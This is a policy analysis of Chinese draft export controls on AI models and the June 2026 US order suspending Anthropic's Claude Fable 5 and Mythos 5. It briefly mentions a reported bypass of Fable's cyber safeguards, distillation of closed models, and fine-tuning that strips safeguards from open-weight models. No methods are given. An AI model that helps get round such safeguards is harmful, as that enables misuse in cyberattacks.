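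The rules are most lenient towards publishing a model's weights, which is the most complete form of transfer. Once the weights are published, anyone in any country can copy them, and MOFCOM can no longer decide who receives them. But a company that installs the same model, unpublished, for one foreign bank needs an ordinary licence. This difference fits the aim reported in July, of preventing foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology for themselves, but it makes little sense if the aim is to keep powerful models away from foreigners.

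Another explanation is commercial. Developers abroad have been adopting Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Much of that adoption depends on open weights. MOFCOM says the automatic licence is meant to support open-source development.

Still, the exclusion for public technology covers only what developers have already published. A company with a new restricted model must apply before releasing it, even if approval is normally immediate. The ministries would know about the release beforehand and could change the terms for later models. So Gradient Flow's advice to keep a backup supplier is still sensible.

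### Registration since 16 October

The draft's licence rules would apply only once the revised Catalogue took effect, but on the day they published the draft, the ministries also imposed a temporary duty to register exports. Until the revised Catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology in the draft must first enter the exporter, recipient, country, technology, intended use and expected value on MOFCOM's website. The duty includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

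Announcement No. 48 requires a company to register in three situations, and MOFCOM can add others by notice. The first two are transferring ownership of a technology abroad and licensing a technology in China for use abroad. The third applies when the owner of a technology in China, or whoever ultimately controls it, becomes a foreign party.

That third condition covers a foreign takeover even if no code or weights leave the country. In 2020 it was unclear whether the rules covered such deals. Now a buyer of a Chinese AI company with listed technology has to expect MOFCOM to learn of the deal before it closes. Manus shows why the first condition matters too. A company might transfer its technology to a new owner in Singapore, which a foreign buyer then acquires. The later sale may involve no technology in China, but the company should have registered the original transfer if the technology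 met the limits in the draft.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that two AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had carried out the registration formalities and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Jiemian News reproduced the Chinese post in *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval and adds that neither company had immediately replied to requests for comment. "Approval" is probably an overstatement, because the announcement requires companies to register but does not make them wait for permission.

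The registrations reassured some of the industry. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) quotes a brokerage analyst who thought they would increase foreign customers' trust in Chinese models, and a start-up founder who said that small companies had held back abroad because they had to judge the limits for themselves. They still have to make some of these judgments, since MOFCOM leaves each exporter to decide whether its technology falls within the draft, and the ranking test makes that difficult for a model near the top ten. According to the same report, MiniMax's registration covers some forthcoming models as well as recent ones, so MOFCOM knew about at least some models before their release.

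## How far does the TikTok case apply to AI models?

Some commentators conclude from the TikTok dispute that a government can decide the terms on which a private company transfers software by listing it as a strategic asset. Zhang (2026), a China specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that technology has a nationality, which depends on where engineers wrote the code and trained the algorithms, and that a company cannot change it by moving its headquarters. *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* (Keller, Chuck and Cummings, 2025) also describes the TikTok agreement as a precedent for governments.

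In January 2026, Trivium China's *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?* predicted that Beijing would use the same regulations on Meta's purchase of Manus as it had on TikTok. This was only partly right, because the government began with those regulations but ended the deal through investment review.

### Six ways a model can leave

None of these writers compares the cases feature by feature. MOFCOM had power over TikTok's algorithm because ByteDance alone owned it, outsiders could not copy it, the buyers were known, and the transfer could not happen until there was a contract. An AI model, or much of what it can do, can reach someone abroad in six ways, but only a company sale and a licensing deal have all four features.

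| Route | One owner | Secret | Known recipient | A step officials can hold up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sale | Yes | Yes, if the model is closed | Yes | The closing of the deal |
| Licence to a foreign company | Yes | Yes, if the model is closed | Yes | The contract and the delivery |
| Open-weight release | Until release | Until release | No | Only the release itself |
| API access | Yes | The weights are | Many customers | No transfer, but the provider can stop the service |
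| Theft | Until the theft | Until the theft | No | None |
| Distillation | Yes, of the original | The weights are, the answers are not | Not reliably | Only access to the original |

The TikTok case applies most closely to the sale of an AI company, but the company may have moved its technology abroad before a buyer appears. Manus had moved 40 core engineers to Singapore months before Meta's offer. Cui Fan, the trade professor who advised ByteDance in 2020, wrote in January that regulators should mainly examine what Manus's people and companies in China had already sent abroad, when and how. In March, officials also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to the Takshashila Institution's *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026). A travel ban keeps a person's knowledge in the country, which is hard to do by licensing code exports.

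A developer that licensed its model would have less lasting power over the licensee than ByteDance has. A recommendation system needs constant retraining, but a language model's weights keep working without the developer's help. Once a foreign company has the weights, the developer can withhold only support and later versions.

Theft bypasses licensing, so a government can only demand better security or punish the thief. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), MOFCOM officials have raised the idea of making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

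Distillation means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This reproduces some of the original model's abilities without copying its weights, and it requires only the access that ordinary customers have. Anthropic, an American AI developer, has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this with its models. China's draft exempts API access, so it would do little to stop anyone from distilling a closed Chinese model.

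### Weights that are already public

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 27 July 2026. If MOFCOM had changed its mind a day later, it could have ordered Moonshot to delete its own files, but Moonshot could not have deleted the copies on other people's machines. Users have also made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

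A licence requirement can still cover a company's next model, which matters because developers replace their best models within months. The government also keeps its power over the company's staff and any sale of the business. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

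One option is to control computing power, because a government can restrict chips and data centres more easily than files. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centres overseas. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement of this and related controls would double America's lead in computing power in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms have to twelve. This would slow the training of new Chinese models but leave the published ones in circulation.

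### The American rule of January 2025

The United States tried to control model weights before China did. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The rule did not cover published weights, so a developer could have avoided the licence by publishing its model's weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. China's draft has a milder form of the same weakness because it grants automatic licences for publication.

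The American rule never took effect, so it gives no evidence about whether licensing weights works. In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. That is fair for published weights, but the Commerce Department had already claimed authority over two closed models when they wrote.

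### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access. The requirement covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, unless they were US citizens or permanent residents. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

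The stated concern was cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and exposed only abilities that other public models already had. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

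Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national-security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

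### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers in his letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. It does this through "is informed" letters, which take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

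The main objection was that using a model over the internet doesn't export it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the US Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

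The rule on foreigners inside the United States has a similar limit. It treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user sees neither the code nor the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply the government could make, that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

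*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible at first sight. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might be covered. But the letter named the models themselves and did not specify any kind of answer. It also applied to every foreign national, although the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

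In a letter published on 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 Act, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to regain permission (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The government lifted the licence requirement in two stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and extended this to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June it withdrew the rest of the requirement, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if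 circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### Controlling users and controlling transfers

Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa asks Fable a question. Answering doesn't transfer any model weights, so a control on technology transfer, such as MOFCOM's draft, would not apply. Under the June order, however, Anthropic would have needed a licence to answer because of the engineer's nationality.

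A transfer control applies to a limited number of events, such as a sale or an installation, while a control on foreign nationals applies to every user, including those who reach the model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for the models in their internal tools and automated agents, since a foreign employee might be using a model without knowing it. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign nationals could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

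But access is much easier to withdraw than weights. Anthropic shut down both models within hours because it still held them. No developer can do that with a model that people have downloaded. The June order therefore shows how much power a government has over a domestic company's closed model, but it shows less about control over a capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable in the company's tests, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not affect.

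### Will China keep publishing its best models?

Since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, some observers have expected Beijing to stop companies from publishing their most capable models. The idea has support in China. At a May 2026 roundtable organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Companies would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and companies would generally not publish technology that directly affects national security.

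Officials also have a security reason for tighter limits. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos have made Beijing worry about cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Others think China gains too much from open models to restrict them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Chinese government agencies, banks and the military can also run the models offline, so no supplier can cut them off.

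Chinese open models spread Chinese influence abroad. Downloads of them overtook those of American open models in 2025, and the legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt them to accept Chinese technical standards. Companies also have their own reasons to publish models. A manager at Zhipu said the company had to be open to enter the American market, where people would not accept its API. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold one of its strongest Qwen models only through an API, so some Chinese models may stay closed whatever the government decides.

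Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided whether to restrict open-weight models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more likely reason for a clampdown.

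The October draft fits Webster's view best. It is milder than Chen's proposal but would give officials a procedure they could later tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of models but is not doing so now. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights carries little risk because few people can run the largest models at scale, and the United States, which has the capacity to run them, already has stronger models. That argument would weaken, and the incentives could change, if Chinese models took the lead or became much cheaper to run.

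Foreign governments could also limit the spread of Chinese models, whatever Beijing permits. *The TikTok playbook is now China's AI strategy*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that Chinese AI developers are winning users abroad as TikTok did and may face the same impasse. Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have opposed broad restrictions, Lawfare reports.

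### The cost of needing permission

Uncertainty can do harm even if a government rarely refuses a licence. Trivium China warned in January that founders who could not tell what counted as a technology transfer would take fewer risks, or would leave China before officials took an interest in them. Controls meant to keep companies in China could therefore lead them to leave. The October draft clarifies some of what counts as a transfer, but its ranking test creates a new uncertainty.

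American developers have less information about when controls might apply. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, the White House said in an executive order that it was not creating a mandatory licensing system for AI. Spencer Fane points out that the letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

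The shutdown also hurt customers. Businesses that used Fable lost access to it for 18 days without warning, and Spencer Fane now advises companies to make sure they can switch to another model. CEPA, a Washington research institute, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The models returned with a small drawback for users, because the filter Anthropic added to satisfy the government blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.
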